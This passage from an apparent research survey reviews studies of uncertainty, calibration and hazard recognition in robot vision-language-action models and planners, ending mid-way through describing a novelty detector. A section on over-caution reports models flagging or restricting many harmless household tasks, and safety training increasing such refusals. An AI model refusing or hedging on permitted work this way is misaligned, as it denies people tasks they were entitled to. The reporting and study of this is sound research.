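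Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid training extra members altogether. They make small random changes to the weights of a finished robot policy and check whether its movements change. For a weight matrix W₀ that takes d inputs, altered copy k uses

W_k = W₀ + (σ/√d) A_k B_kᵀ,

where A_k and B_k are narrow matrices of random numbers and σ sets the size of the change. Their main tests used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, with four altered copies beside the original. All five receive the same camera image, robot state, instruction and starting noise. The score is the variance of their planned movements, averaged over the next few moments and over each component of the action, and the robot carries out only the original model's plan.

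Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated trials on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects, changes the surroundings or alters an object's colour, texture or size. The trials fell into 12 groups of 500. As a comparison, they left the weights alone and sampled several movements from the original model using different starting noise. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones:

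| Test | Altered weights | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 groups | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| Moved objects, tasks about spatial relations | 96.1% | 94.3% |
| Moved objects, tasks about different objects | 64.0% | 48.4% |
| Real robot, unfamiliar black cup | 86.2% | 80.3% |

Altering the weights worked better than sampling in every simulated group. In one run, the policy grasped a bowl correctly but carried it to where the plate had been during training, and the score passed the alarm threshold before the failure. So the score can still flag a policy that is following a memorised habit, even though all the copies come from one pretrained model. The detector did poorly on moved objects, missing many failures or raising many false alarms in a group where the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs and warnings were most needed.

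For the real-robot test, Lee and Har fine-tuned the policy on 50 demonstrations with a green cup and then gave it a black one. The altered-weight score did well over 50 trials, but a detector that looks for unfamiliar embeddings did better, with an AUROC of 94.8%. The best size for the weight changes was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 40%, worse than chance. They chose the size using 30 runs with the green cup, including 10 failures, so the method needs some failures for tuning, though no further training.

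Römer and colleagues also tried randomly changing the weights of one policy on their robot arm. With the same small amount of computation for each check, this reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 70% for two separately fine-tuned policies. Fine-tuning a second policy added little beyond random changes to one policy. This may be partly because the two policies split only after pretraining, but a two-point gap is too small to tell.

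## Robots that pick out the right object and fail to handle it

A robot that finds the right wine glass and then drops it has a different problem from one that reaches for a mug. Most robot tests score only whether the robot finished the task, so they can't tell these failures apart. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, separated them with INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks, many of them variations on "put the carrot on the plate". They gave each model three scores:

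- Intention is the share of runs in which the gripper came within five centimetres of the object it had to pick up.
- Grasp is the share in which the gripper took hold of that object at any point.
- Success is the share in which the robot finished the task.

An object counted as familiar if it appeared in BridgeV2, the collection of robot demonstrations the researchers used for fine-tuning. The unfamiliar objects included a cola can, a keyboard and a wheel. All are common on the internet, so they are still easy to recognise.

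The researchers tested two versions of the vision-language-action model π0, both built on the same pretrained vision-language model, PaliGemma. One started from π0's released weights, which already reflected a large private collection of robot data, and then trained on BridgeV2. The other had no robot data except BridgeV2. Each cell gives intention, grasp and success:

| Tasks | π0 with earlier robot data | π0 with BridgeV2 only |
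|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, familiar objects | 99.0% / 77.8% / 47.6% | 100% / 87.2% / 68.1% |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8% / 64.2% / 49.3% | 91.3% / 77.4% / 66.3% |
| Unfamiliar target to put it on | 100% / 66.1% / 24.4% | 99.2% / 71.1% / 44.2% |
| Both unfamiliar | 84.7% / 56.9% / 21.5% | 91.3% / 88.2% / 75.7% |
| Average, including reworded instructions and distracting objects | 84.5% / 54.4% / 30.4% | 89.5% / 66.7% / 48.9% |

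Fang and colleagues call the difference between the first and last scores an intention-action gap. In their view, the vision-language model gives the robot a general sense of what to do but doesn't make its movements reliable.

### How much of the gap comes from unfamiliar objects

In tasks with unfamiliar targets, the model scored 100% for intention and 24.4% for success. The intention score concerns the object the robot picks up, which was familiar in those tasks, so the 100% is not evidence that the model recognised the wheel or the keyboard.

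Even on the original tasks, where everything was familiar, the first model's intention score was 51 points above its success score. The gap narrowed to 45 points when the object to pick up was unfamiliar and widened to 76 when the target was unfamiliar. For the model with only BridgeV2 data, the gap was 32 points on the original tasks and 16 when both objects were unfamiliar.

That second model is the cleaner test, because outsiders can't check which objects were in π0's private robot data. It was not trained on robot data that included the unfamiliar objects, yet it succeeded more often with two of them (75.7%) than on the original tasks (68.1%). The two versions also handled the robot's state and actions slightly differently, which helped the second, so the table doesn't show that the earlier robot data did harm.

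Success often depended more on the particular object than on whether it was familiar. SpatialVLA, another of the models, grasped an unfamiliar Pepsi can in 87.5% of runs but a familiar carrot in only 41.7%, perhaps because a can suits the gripper better. The difficulty of the movement matters too. When the first π0 model had to stack one cube on another, it grasped the cube in 86% of runs but finished the task in 26%.

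Changing only the target to an unfamiliar object sometimes shifted the grasp rate by as much as 40%, even though the robot still had to pick up the same object in the same way. Inexperience with handling the target can't explain this, because the grasp happens before the robot reaches the target. More likely, the new object in the picture disturbed a skill the robot already had.

In some tasks the first π0 model failed to pick out the right object. It often went for the wrong one when the instruction referred to a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable and a toy bunny stood nearby, even though PaliGemma could interpret the instruction before any robot training. Across tasks that combined indirect descriptions with distracting objects, the first model's intention score fell to 38.9%. Fine-tuning on robot data can therefore weaken the knowledge that is supposed to keep the novelty signal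 low.

INT-ACT shows robots failing with recognisable objects, but it did not measure the models' confidence, which may have been very low in the failed runs.

### Reading confidence from a movement

OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, describes each movement by seven components, much as RT-2 does, and chooses a numbered bin for each. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the probability of the chosen bin for each component and average them:

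c_t = (1/D) Σ_d max_k p_{t,k}^(d),

where D is the number of components, k runs over the bins and t is the time step. If six components have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.4, the confidence is about 0.83. As in RT-2, no component represents grip force, so doubt about how hard to squeeze has no direct place in this average.

The researchers compared each model's confidence before the robot's first movement with whether the robot finished the task. They ran 500 trials per model on each set of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. All the models had been fine-tuned for these tasks.

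| Model and task set | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 |

OpenVLA's calibration errors were probably mostly overconfidence, because averaging its confidence in a way that gives lower values reduced the errors overall. If so, its average confidence would have been about 91% to 94% on all four task sets, while its success rate ranged from 53% to 88%. This pattern is consistent with confidence that barely responds to difficulty, although the model had practised these tasks.

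Overconfidence isn't universal, however. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of trials on one set, so its calibration error of 0.162 must come almost entirely from underconfidence. UniVLA outputs compressed codes that a decoder turns into movements, and Zollo and Zemel suggest that the probabilities of such codes may track success less closely.

More fundamentally, these probabilities describe the next movement, not the outcome. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm is moving. A model that learns from them will be unsure whether to open or close the gripper, though the choice doesn't affect the task. Conversely, if every demonstration lifts the mug once the gripper has closed, a model can be nearly certain that lifting comes next, even when the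 mug is too heavy for the gripper to hold.

Zollo and Zemel found that confidence was most informative near the middle of a task, when the difference in confidence between successful and failed runs tended to be greatest. By the end, the difference had nearly disappeared. They point out that a policy can still assign high confidence to its next movement after a failure it can't reverse.

The robot's confidence sometimes dropped early enough to be useful. In one run, where the task was to put a wine bottle on a rack, its confidence fell sharply before it touched the bottle and knocked it over. Stopping the robot whenever its confidence was unusually low near an object might have prevented this, but would also have interrupted some successful runs.

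Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a model to predict failures from the sequence of action probabilities, using runs with known results. It matched or beat an earlier method that used the robot model's internal activity, on both simulated and real-robot data. The probabilities therefore contain information about coming failures that is not obvious from their raw values.

### Confidence without action probabilities

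Many newer models, including π0.5, produce continuous movements and have no bins to read probabilities from. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, instead measure how well a robot's successful demonstrations cover the current situation:

1. The software gives every step of the demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s. A small network learns to predict each list from the model's internal features at that step.
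2. Where many steps look alike, the network's best prediction is the average of their random lists, which is close to zero. If n steps share the same features, the average squared value of the prediction is expected to be 1/n, so it is 1 for a step seen once and 0.01 for a step seen a hundred times.
3. The software combines these scores over the run so far into a number u, and converts it into a probability of success:

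   P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(αu − β)),

   where α and β come from a small set of runs with known outcomes, including failures.

The reference set here is the robot's own demonstrations, so wide coverage on the internet does not by itself make the score low.

With π0.5 on LIBERO, this confidence separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 87.6% and had a calibration error of 0.062. Always predicting the average success rate gave a lower calibration error, 0.017, but an AUROC of only 50%.

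The real-robot results are weaker. Huang and colleagues ran 151 trials with a robot arm and reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better. The last column is worked out from the number of successes:

| Task | Successes | Brier score | Score for always stating the task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
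| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The comparison slightly favors the constant, since nobody knows the exact success rate in advance. But the confidence did no better than the constant on any of the three tasks, so these trials give little evidence that it could predict which attempts would fail.

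### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

Zollo and Zemel tested only situations like those in the fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues also used two altered versions of LIBERO, with changes to features such as the objects, layout, camera and lighting. The success rate of π0.5 fell from about 91% to 67% on one and 54% on the other, yet the calibration error was only 0.020 and 0.043. However, before testing, they refitted α and β for each altered set using runs with known outcomes, which a robot in a new kitchen does not have. Even after refitting, a few failures under some changes in meaning or lighting seem to have had very high confidence.

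A model's movements can also remain steady when it is about to fail. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success from 57 runs in 100 to 17. They measured uncertainty by making small random changes to each image and checking how much the chosen movements varied. Within the failed runs, this variation identified the steps just before a failure no better than chance (AUROC 49.6%).

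A simple classifier reading OpenVLA's internal activity scored 97.2% on the same steps. The internal activity therefore contained information that the output did not, as with the language models that recognised names but did not express doubt. That score is probably too high, because the training and test runs began from the same positions. It fell to 68.9% when the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it. The classifier also gave more than three warnings per run on undisturbed images.

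Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times with changes to the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or robot's starting position. OpenVLA succeeded 751 times and failed 649, so a robot that stopped at every unfamiliar input would have given up unnecessarily on more than half of these runs.

The changes were fairly easy to detect from the model's embeddings before the robot moved. A classifier trained on examples of the changes reached an AUROC of 94.5%, and a simple distance from familiar inputs reached 81.8%. OpenVLA's embeddings therefore still differed between usual and altered scenes, despite its internet pretraining. Zhu and colleagues also saw the policy give lifting commands as if it had grasped an object that was not secure. In these cases the initial input may look normal, and the problem appears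 only when the gripper closes.

All these alterations affected what the robot saw, what it was told or where things were, but none made an object heavier, hotter or easier to break.

### Recognising contact from pictures

A vision-language model could also watch the robot and warn when something goes wrong, which requires it to detect contact. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this with TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes of a robot moving around a home with a person. The simulator records every contact, so the right answers don't depend on human judgement.

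Each model received images from three moments in a clip. In one task, it classified the robot as moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it predicted whether either kind of collision was about to happen. Each task had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers. The main score, Macro-F1, averages performance over the three answers, so a model can't do well by favouring one of them.

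| | Current contact | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all camera views | 56.2% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all camera views | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, all camera views | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Human expert, all camera views | 74.1% | 75.3% |

The models' main weakness was recognizing contact with the surroundings, such as walls and furniture. Averaged over the models and types of input, accuracy was 21.5% when the robot was touching its surroundings and 39% when it was touching the person. For collisions about to happen, accuracy was 34.1% for the surroundings and 57% for the person. In about half of the errors on coming collisions with the surroundings, the models predicted a collision with the person instead. The person is usually the most noticeable thing in the picture.

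In one example, a wall filled the view of the camera on the gripper, but the model concluded there was no collision because the robot's body was behind the camera. The model detected the wall but did not infer what its closeness meant for the robot. Depth images, which record how far away each point is, did not reliably help. The models received no measurements of the robot's position to combine with those distances.

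Gemini Robotics-ER, which has extra training for robotics, raised fewer false alarms but was no better overall at recognising contact. Using only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, it wrongly warned of a collision in 34% of near misses, compared with 77% for GPT-5.5. Training can therefore make a model warn less often without making it better at telling which situations are dangerous.

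Some of the difficulty comes from the cameras. With only those two views, the human expert also did worst on contact with the surroundings, because no camera showed the robot's whole body and a light touch left no visible trace. A bumper or force sensor would detect many of these contacts. TouchSafeBench shows that a model watching through cameras can miss contact, though newer models may do better. It covers collisions of the robot's body, not the pressure of a gripper on a glass, and it does not record confidence, so it can't show whether the model would have been unsure if asked.

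### The missing direct test

Testing the argument requires an experiment that keeps an object's appearance the same, changes its weight, temperature or fragility, and records the model's confidence. As of December 2026, no such experiment appears to have been published, though several studies include part of it.

*PhyDEX*, the benchmark of throwing tasks, varies objects' physical properties independently of their appearance. The simulator multiplies an object's mass by 0.5 to 2, shifts its centre of mass by up to 15 millimetres in each direction and changes its friction by up to 20%. The benchmark measures whether models succeed but not how confident they are. Three vision-language-action models each succeeded in fewer than 3% of throws overall. Many attempts failed before the throw, since the models grasped the object in only about 21% of runs. But telling the models the true physical properties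 roughly doubled success on the simplest throwing task, so the hidden values did affect performance.

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tests something closer to household handling. The study made containers from LIBERO heavier, as if someone had filled them, without changing their shape. A white mug, for example, went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Either the instruction mentioned the contents or the picture showed them, so the robots had a clue that the object was heavier. Six models attempted 23 tasks with the original and the heavier objects.

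The models succeeded less often with the heavier objects, and most lifted them in much the same way as before. Three changed their movements in response to the new wording or picture rather than the weight. People lift heavy objects more slowly, but none of the models did. In one run with π0.5, the full mug slipped from the gripper.

Xu also tested how easily a simple classifier could recover an object's properties from the models' internal activity. Seven models contained some information about mass and fragility, but less than about what kind of thing the object was. After robot training, mass and fragility were harder to recover from the activity for the object's name than in the original vision-language models, but slightly easier to recover from the activity for the camera image. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels based on object names, so this test covers the typical mass and fragility of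 a kind of object, not the properties of a particular one.

These results support the claim that models handle objects by habit, even when they have a clue that something has changed. They don't show that the models were confident, because a model could repeat its usual lift and still give that movement a low probability.

The tools for a direct test exist. *ViTacPhys* (2026) combines vision and touch to predict mass, stiffness and friction, and tests grasping on objects that look similar but have different properties. On new objects from known categories, it identified mass correctly in 87.5% of cases and friction in 97.5%. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) uses a vision-language model only for a first guess about an object. It keeps a separate estimate of the object's hidden physical properties, with its uncertainty, and updates it by touch. Researchers could track how the uncertainty changes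 in such a system as the robot makes contact.

A direct test could use an opaque jug that a robot has only ever lifted empty. Researchers could fill it with cold water, fill it with hot water or replace it with a thin glass copy painted to match. Before contact, a model that receives only the picture and the instruction must give the same confidence for every jug. Measurements would be more informative after contact, when the arm sags or a fingertip sensor registers heat. Researchers could also compare a second robot that had practised with both full and empty jugs, and so had a reason to learn that the jug's appearance does not determine its weight.

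Researchers would also have to repeat the test on models with different amounts of internet pretraining but the same robot data. If confidence stayed high only in the heavily pretrained models, that would strongly support the argument. If it stayed equally high in all of them, the likelier causes would be the missing sensors or the way robot policies learn from demonstrations.

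## Whether knowing about hazards makes up for a missing novelty signal

The strongest reply to the argument about missing novelty signals is that a robot planner can take precautions without registering anything unfamiliar, because its pretraining data covers burns, bleach and broken glass in detail. A careful cook similarly uses a cloth to pick up every pan on a stove, even pans they have used for years, because they know that pans on stoves are often hot and that using a cloth takes almost no effort.

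On this view, the knowledge of hazards gained from pretraining more than makes up for the missing novelty signal. A high novelty score shows only that something is unusual, whereas knowledge of a hazard also suggests what to do about it. A robot that relied on novelty alone might stop for a toy duck it had never lifted and then grab a familiar pan that happened to be hot.

A simple rule makes the reply more precise. If p is the probability that the pan is hot, L the cost of gripping a hot pan and c the cost of checking, the robot should check when

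p × L > c.

The rule does not measure novelty. If ruining a gripper is 100 times as bad as having to take a heat-sensor reading, the robot should check whenever the chance of heat is above 1%. If it can check only by calling its owner, and a call is 20 times as bad as a sensor reading, the threshold rises to 20%. Text can supply rough estimates of the chance of heat and the harm it would do, although its many warnings about hot pans may inflate the estimated chance.

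Knowing a rule about a hazard helps only if the planner considers the hazard without being prompted and then chooses an action that deals with it. The planner also has to leave harmless situations alone. Models differ greatly in how well they do these things.

### Naming dangers and respecting a robot's limits

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of physical safety from Google DeepMind's robotics group. It has three parts:

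- **Injury.** Models read 319 short scenarios based on US emergency department reports, such as a three-year-old with one of a grandmother's pills in their mouth. They name the likeliest injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action would change the risk and how severe an injury could still be.
- **Video.** Models watch 287 generated clips of five to ten seconds, of which 94 show a realistic injury. They judge whether the person is at risk and give the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
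- **Constraints.** Models see 164 images, each with a rule about the robot, for example that one arm can carry at most 10 kilograms. They point to the objects that the robot may handle, and a single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. This supports the first part of the reply, since the models clearly know a lot about hazards. They did worse when an action was involved, with the top models scoring about 74% on its effect and 66% on how severe an injury could be afterwards.

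When the models were given video instead of text, GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only modestly. Gemini's estimates of the last moment to step in were off by about 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the half-second or less that a glass takes to fall from a worktop to the floor.

On the constraints part, the models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues call this an embodiment gap: models have trouble combining visual input with the limits of a particular robot's body. They report the most errors for rules about the shape and type of the gripper, and suggest that models were trained on too little information about hardware limits. However, their figures show each rule type's share of all violations. Gripper rules accounted for 20% of GPT-5's violations and 26.1% of Claude Opus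 4.1's, but they made up 22.6% of the test, so they may be no harder than the other rules.

Rules about temperature made up 11% of the test and 10.8% of GPT-5's violations, so GPT-5 seems to have broken them about as often as other rules. Missing sensors can't explain all of these errors, because the images showed signs of temperature, such as steam or frost.

In one example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 recognised a danger but still gave a dangerous answer. It was told that the gripper must not touch anything hot from friction, and was shown a picture of a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section. In its reasoning, it wrote that this section was the part to avoid. But it misread the request as asking for the forbidden object and answered with the section's coordinates, so a robot acting on them would have reached for the hot rope.

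Jindal and colleagues then trained this model on 200 more labelled images, with sample reasoning that listed every object and marked whether the rule allowed it. The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the major models they tested. It improved without physical practice, which suggests that part of the embodiment gap comes from applying rules badly rather than a lack of handling experience.

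### Dealing with a hazard during a task

ASIMOV-2.0 always directs the model's attention to safety, whereas a household robot usually has some other job to do. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters by giving the same model the same simulated kitchen scene in two roles. As a safety judge, the model had to say whether the scene contained a hazard and, if so, identify it. As a robot in the middle of a task, such as washing a knife, it had to choose the next action. The robot's instructions were to deal with any hazard first, and they included an example of how to do so.

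In the main comparison, the models received a text description of the true state of the scene along with the image, so poor perception can't explain most of the failures. The table gives the share of hazards the model recognised as a judge, the share it dealt with as a robot, and how often the two results agreed:

| Hazard | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recognised / dealt with / agreement | Qwen3-VL 32B: recognised / dealt with / agreement |
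|---|---|---|
| Metal or flammable object in a microwave | 100% / 92.9% / 92.9% | 75.7% / 0.7% / 25.0% |
| Cabinet left open (fall or trip) | 76.5% / 11.8% / 35.3% | 16.0% / 4.7% / 83.1% |
| Stove burner left on | 100% / 100% / 100% | 99.5% / 71.2% / 70.7% |
| Phone, book or paper towels in a sink | 85.7% / 35.7% / 35.7% | 60.4% / 1.9% / 41.5% |
| Fridge left open | 100% / 91.7% / 91.7% | 9.5% / 15.1% / 78.6% |
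| Object needed for the task on a dirty floor | 92.9% / 28.6% / 35.7% | 82.4% / 24.3% / 34.6% |
| Average | 92.5% / 60.1% / 65.2% | 57.2% / 19.7% / 55.6% |

Agreement includes cases where the model failed in both roles, so a high score isn't always good. Qwen's 83.1% for open cabinets comes mostly from cases where it missed the hazard in both roles. Gemini's scores for individual hazards are rough, since the researchers tested it on only 100 examples to save money.

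Of these hazards, the lit burner is the most similar to the hot pan. Gemini 2.5 Pro dealt with every burner when the text description was available. With the image alone, it still recognised every lit burner when acting as a judge, but dealt with only 29.4% of them when acting as a robot. Qwen2.5-VL 72B showed a similar drop, from 94.4% to 12.1%. With only the image, both models usually carried on with the task even though they could recognise the lit burner as a hazard.

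Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then ran a second copy of each open model as a safety judge and passed its findings to the copy acting as the robot. With this help, Qwen3-VL 32B dealt with 71.1% of the microwave hazards, up from 0.7%, and its average rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. But its rate for burners fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

Under the strict scoring, only one corrective action counted for each hazard, and the model had to label the step as removing a hazard. A robot that switched off the burner but labeled the step differently would have failed. Even so, the large improvement on microwaves suggests that the model had the necessary knowledge and needed something to trigger its use. A novelty signal could do that, which makes it harder to argue that hazard knowledge can replace the signal.

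In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem without using images. Their scene descriptions list each object's properties, including its temperature and material. In one test, models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold and dangerous when it is hot. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, including 98% of those in the fire category, which covers hot stoves. It also scored 100% on damage to objects, but that category covers hazards like phones in water rather than broken glass.

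In the other test, models planned 243 household tasks in scenes with about 12 potential hazards each. Without any reminder about safety, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93.4% of the tasks, but only 35.8% both successfully and safely. Several kinds of help raised the second figure:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Examples of safe plans | 58.0% |
| General safety guidelines | 67.5% |
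| Both | 76.1% |
| Both, plus a review of its own plan | 78.2% |

Some drop is expected because each plan has many chances to go wrong. If the model avoided each of 12 hazards independently 99.2% of the time, about 91% of its plans would be safe (0.992¹² ≈ 0.91). Without help, only 37.5% were safe, so accumulated small errors can explain only a little of the drop. Some of the remaining drop is less worrying, because a plan also counted as unsafe if it left a cabinet or fridge open at the end.

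The guidelines gave general advice, such as keeping items away from places where they could overheat. A model that recognises nearly every unsafe action when asked should not have needed that information, so the guidelines probably worked mainly as a reminder. The models in these two studies often produced plans that did not reflect warnings learned from text. This gives some reason to doubt that such warnings would make a planner more uncertain around a hazard such as a hot pan, although neither study measured confidence.

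### How current models choose a response

The newest models do better at noticing that a situation needs care. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and other models on 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 tasks with image sequences. Many of the single-image tasks shared a picture but had different instructions. For each task, the model had to choose to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask for missing information or refuse. In the sequences, it could also try to recover from a failure or hand the problem to a person. An answer counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right type of response, identified any risk and proposed a workable next step.

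| Right response | Claude Opus 5.5: images / sequences | GPT-6 Astra: images / sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 48.5% / 56.1% | 57.2% / 70.2% |
| Refuse | 82.4% / 79.7% | 69.1% / 64.6% |
| Ask for missing information | 47.6% / 77.8% | 56.7% / 82.2% |
| Go ahead with precautions | 45.9% / 51.2% | 43.2% / 48.1% |
| All cases | 56.1% / 61.5% | 55.8% / 57.2% |

The models seldom went straight ahead when they should have held back. On the single images, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.6% of such cases and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5%. These low rates are the best evidence that knowing about hazards can make up for a missing novelty signal.

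Choosing the right precautions was harder. Among the sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes chose the right type of response and identified the right risk, but its proposed handling was still wrong in 27.1% of those cases. For example, a robot might correctly decide that a pan needs care but choose a precaution that doesn't protect its fingertips.

EmbodiSafety also makes the first step easier than it would be in a home. Its prompt defines the possible responses and asks the model to inspect the objects and their arrangement, but a planner told only to clear the stove gets no such prompt. The low miss rates therefore show what current models can do when they look for hazards. SafetyALFRED and CAPSafe give reasons to doubt that a planner will always look, though both studies used older models, and nobody appears to have repeated their comparisons on GPT-6 Astra or Claude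 Opus 5.5.

### The cost of too much caution

A planner that treated everything as dangerous would miss no hazards, so a planner's score on hazards means little without its score on safe tasks. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested both with 329 real photographs, each paired with a proposed action. In one example, a plant stands above a power strip. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip away is safe. Other harmless cases keep the action and remove the hazard, such as watering a plant with no power strip below it.

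Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 83.3% of the harmless cases to be risky. Its overall accuracy was 58.4%, the highest of any model in the test, while people scored 85.6% on a sample of the cases. It also reported hazards in 87.1% of the SafetyALFRED scenes that contained none, even with a text description of the scene. It had to name the right hazard to earn its 92.5% recognition score there, but a robot that raised false alarms that often would be hard to use.

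Choi and colleagues trained small models to check each proposed action before the robot carries it out. The larger of the two raised fewer false alarms than the big commercial models, but its overall accuracy was only 54.3%. They also found that when a warning gave a planner the correct type of risk and the correct hazard, the planner's response matched a human safety plan 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong. An accurate warning is therefore much more useful than a vague sense of danger, which supports the claim that good hazard knowledge would be better than a bare novelty alarm.

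Newer models are still cautious. In EmbodiSafety, GPT-6 Astra did not go straight ahead with 41.7% of the harmless tasks shown in single images, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not with 49.2%. If GPT-6 Astra's rate held for a robot that took 200 harmless steps a day, the robot would hesitate over about 83 of them. The figure includes unnecessary precautions as well as questions and refusals, so how much this matters depends on the response. Using a cloth on a cold pan takes only a few extra seconds, which is much less of a burden than a needless call to the owner.

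Safety training can make over-caution worse. Cui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 40,000 safety examples. In the image sequences, the trained model never went straight ahead when it should have held back, but it restricted 71.9% of harmless tasks, up from 47.4% before training. It also handed 55.6% of the failures it could have fixed to a person, up from 7.1%. The trade-off was much better on single images, where the trained model restricted 17.4% of harmless tasks and went ahead in 7% of the cases where it should have held back, so a safer model doesn't have to be heavily over-cautious.

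Other tests have found the opposite bias. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,512 ordinary-looking scenes with one safe and one dangerous instruction. In one living room, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison allowed 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the dangerous ones. They judged both instructions correctly for just 24.1% of the scenes.

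Models may respond more to how dangerous a scene looks than to what the robot is about to do, which could explain both results. Choi and colleagues' photographs often contain an obvious hazard that the action doesn't set off, while Lu and colleagues removed any scene that looked unsafe before the robot acted. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so this explanation is only an inference. If it is right, knowing about hazards probably won't help much with the hot pan, because a pan on a burner that someone has just switched off looks ordinary.

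### The pan, the bottle and the glass

Hazard knowledge can lead a planner to treat every pan on a stove as possibly hot, but the planner can't determine from that knowledge alone whether a particular pan is hot now. EmbodiSafety shows the same limit in its review of an example with a hot pan. The review kept the original safety decision but deleted a claim that a blue flame was visible, because the pan hid the place where the flame would be.

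The robot can still be safe if it checks every pan on a stove with a heat sensor or handles them all with a heatproof tool. The reply works best here because the robot doesn't need to find the pan unusual or guess its temperature. CAPSafe also suggests that models can use the reading well, since Gemini 3 Pro recognised nearly all the fire hazards when the text stated the temperature. Without a sensor or a suitable tool, the robot has to ask about every pan, wait long enough for any pan to have cooled, or take the risk.

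For the unlabelled bottle, knowing about hazards is enough for some tasks. A planner can follow the usual advice to keep the bottle upright and away from food and never to mix its contents with anything. The robot can then move the bottle to a shelf safely without finding out what is inside, but if it is told to clean the sink with the liquid, it has to ask what the liquid is. In EmbodiSafety, the two leading models made fully correct requests for missing information in only about half of the single-image cases that needed them, though they did much better with sequences.

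There is also less evidence on chemicals than on heat. Choi and colleagues found that models tended to miss chemical exposure and contamination while favouring more visible dangers such as fire and sharp objects. CAPSafe has no category for chemicals, and the EmbodiSafety scores combine all kinds of hazards. An unmarked bottle has few visible signs of danger, so models may overlook it.

Hazard knowledge is enough for a planner to lift a drinking glass slowly and keep it away from the edge of the table. ASIMOV-2.0 includes rules about which materials a robot may handle, but the model only has to point to the allowed objects. A model can correctly point to a fragile glass without knowing how much force the glass can take.

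The checking rule also fails here. A robot can measure a pan's temperature before touching it, but it can't measure how a glass will slip without gripping it, and the grip is the risky part. Using as little force as possible isn't safe either, because a looser grip makes the robot more likely to drop the glass. A robot with fingertip sensors could start gently and tighten its grip whenever the glass began to slip. Hazard knowledge may be enough to suggest that method, but the robot still has to find the right force by handling the glass.

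## Measuring novelty against the robot's own experience

Developers can keep a robot's pretrained network but measure familiarity against the robot's own experience. They store the network's embeddings of scenes in which the robot has worked, then score each new scene by its distance from the stored embeddings. A wine glass can then count as new if the robot has never encountered one, even though wine glasses appear in millions of web photographs. Scoring by nearest-neighbour distance worked well on photographs, and several groups have built similar detectors for robots.

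### One score before the robot moves

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses such a distance to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, reason about it first or refuse.

1. The software takes one embedding of the camera images and one of the instruction from the robot model's pretrained networks, which it leaves unchanged. It scales each to length 1, joins them and compresses the result to 64 numbers, z.
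2. Developers have already done the same for the starting scenes of successful runs, including some with extra reasoning added to the instruction. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these points, which describes them as three overlapping clusters. Each cluster k has a centre μ_k and a matrix Σ_k that records how widely its points spread in each direction.
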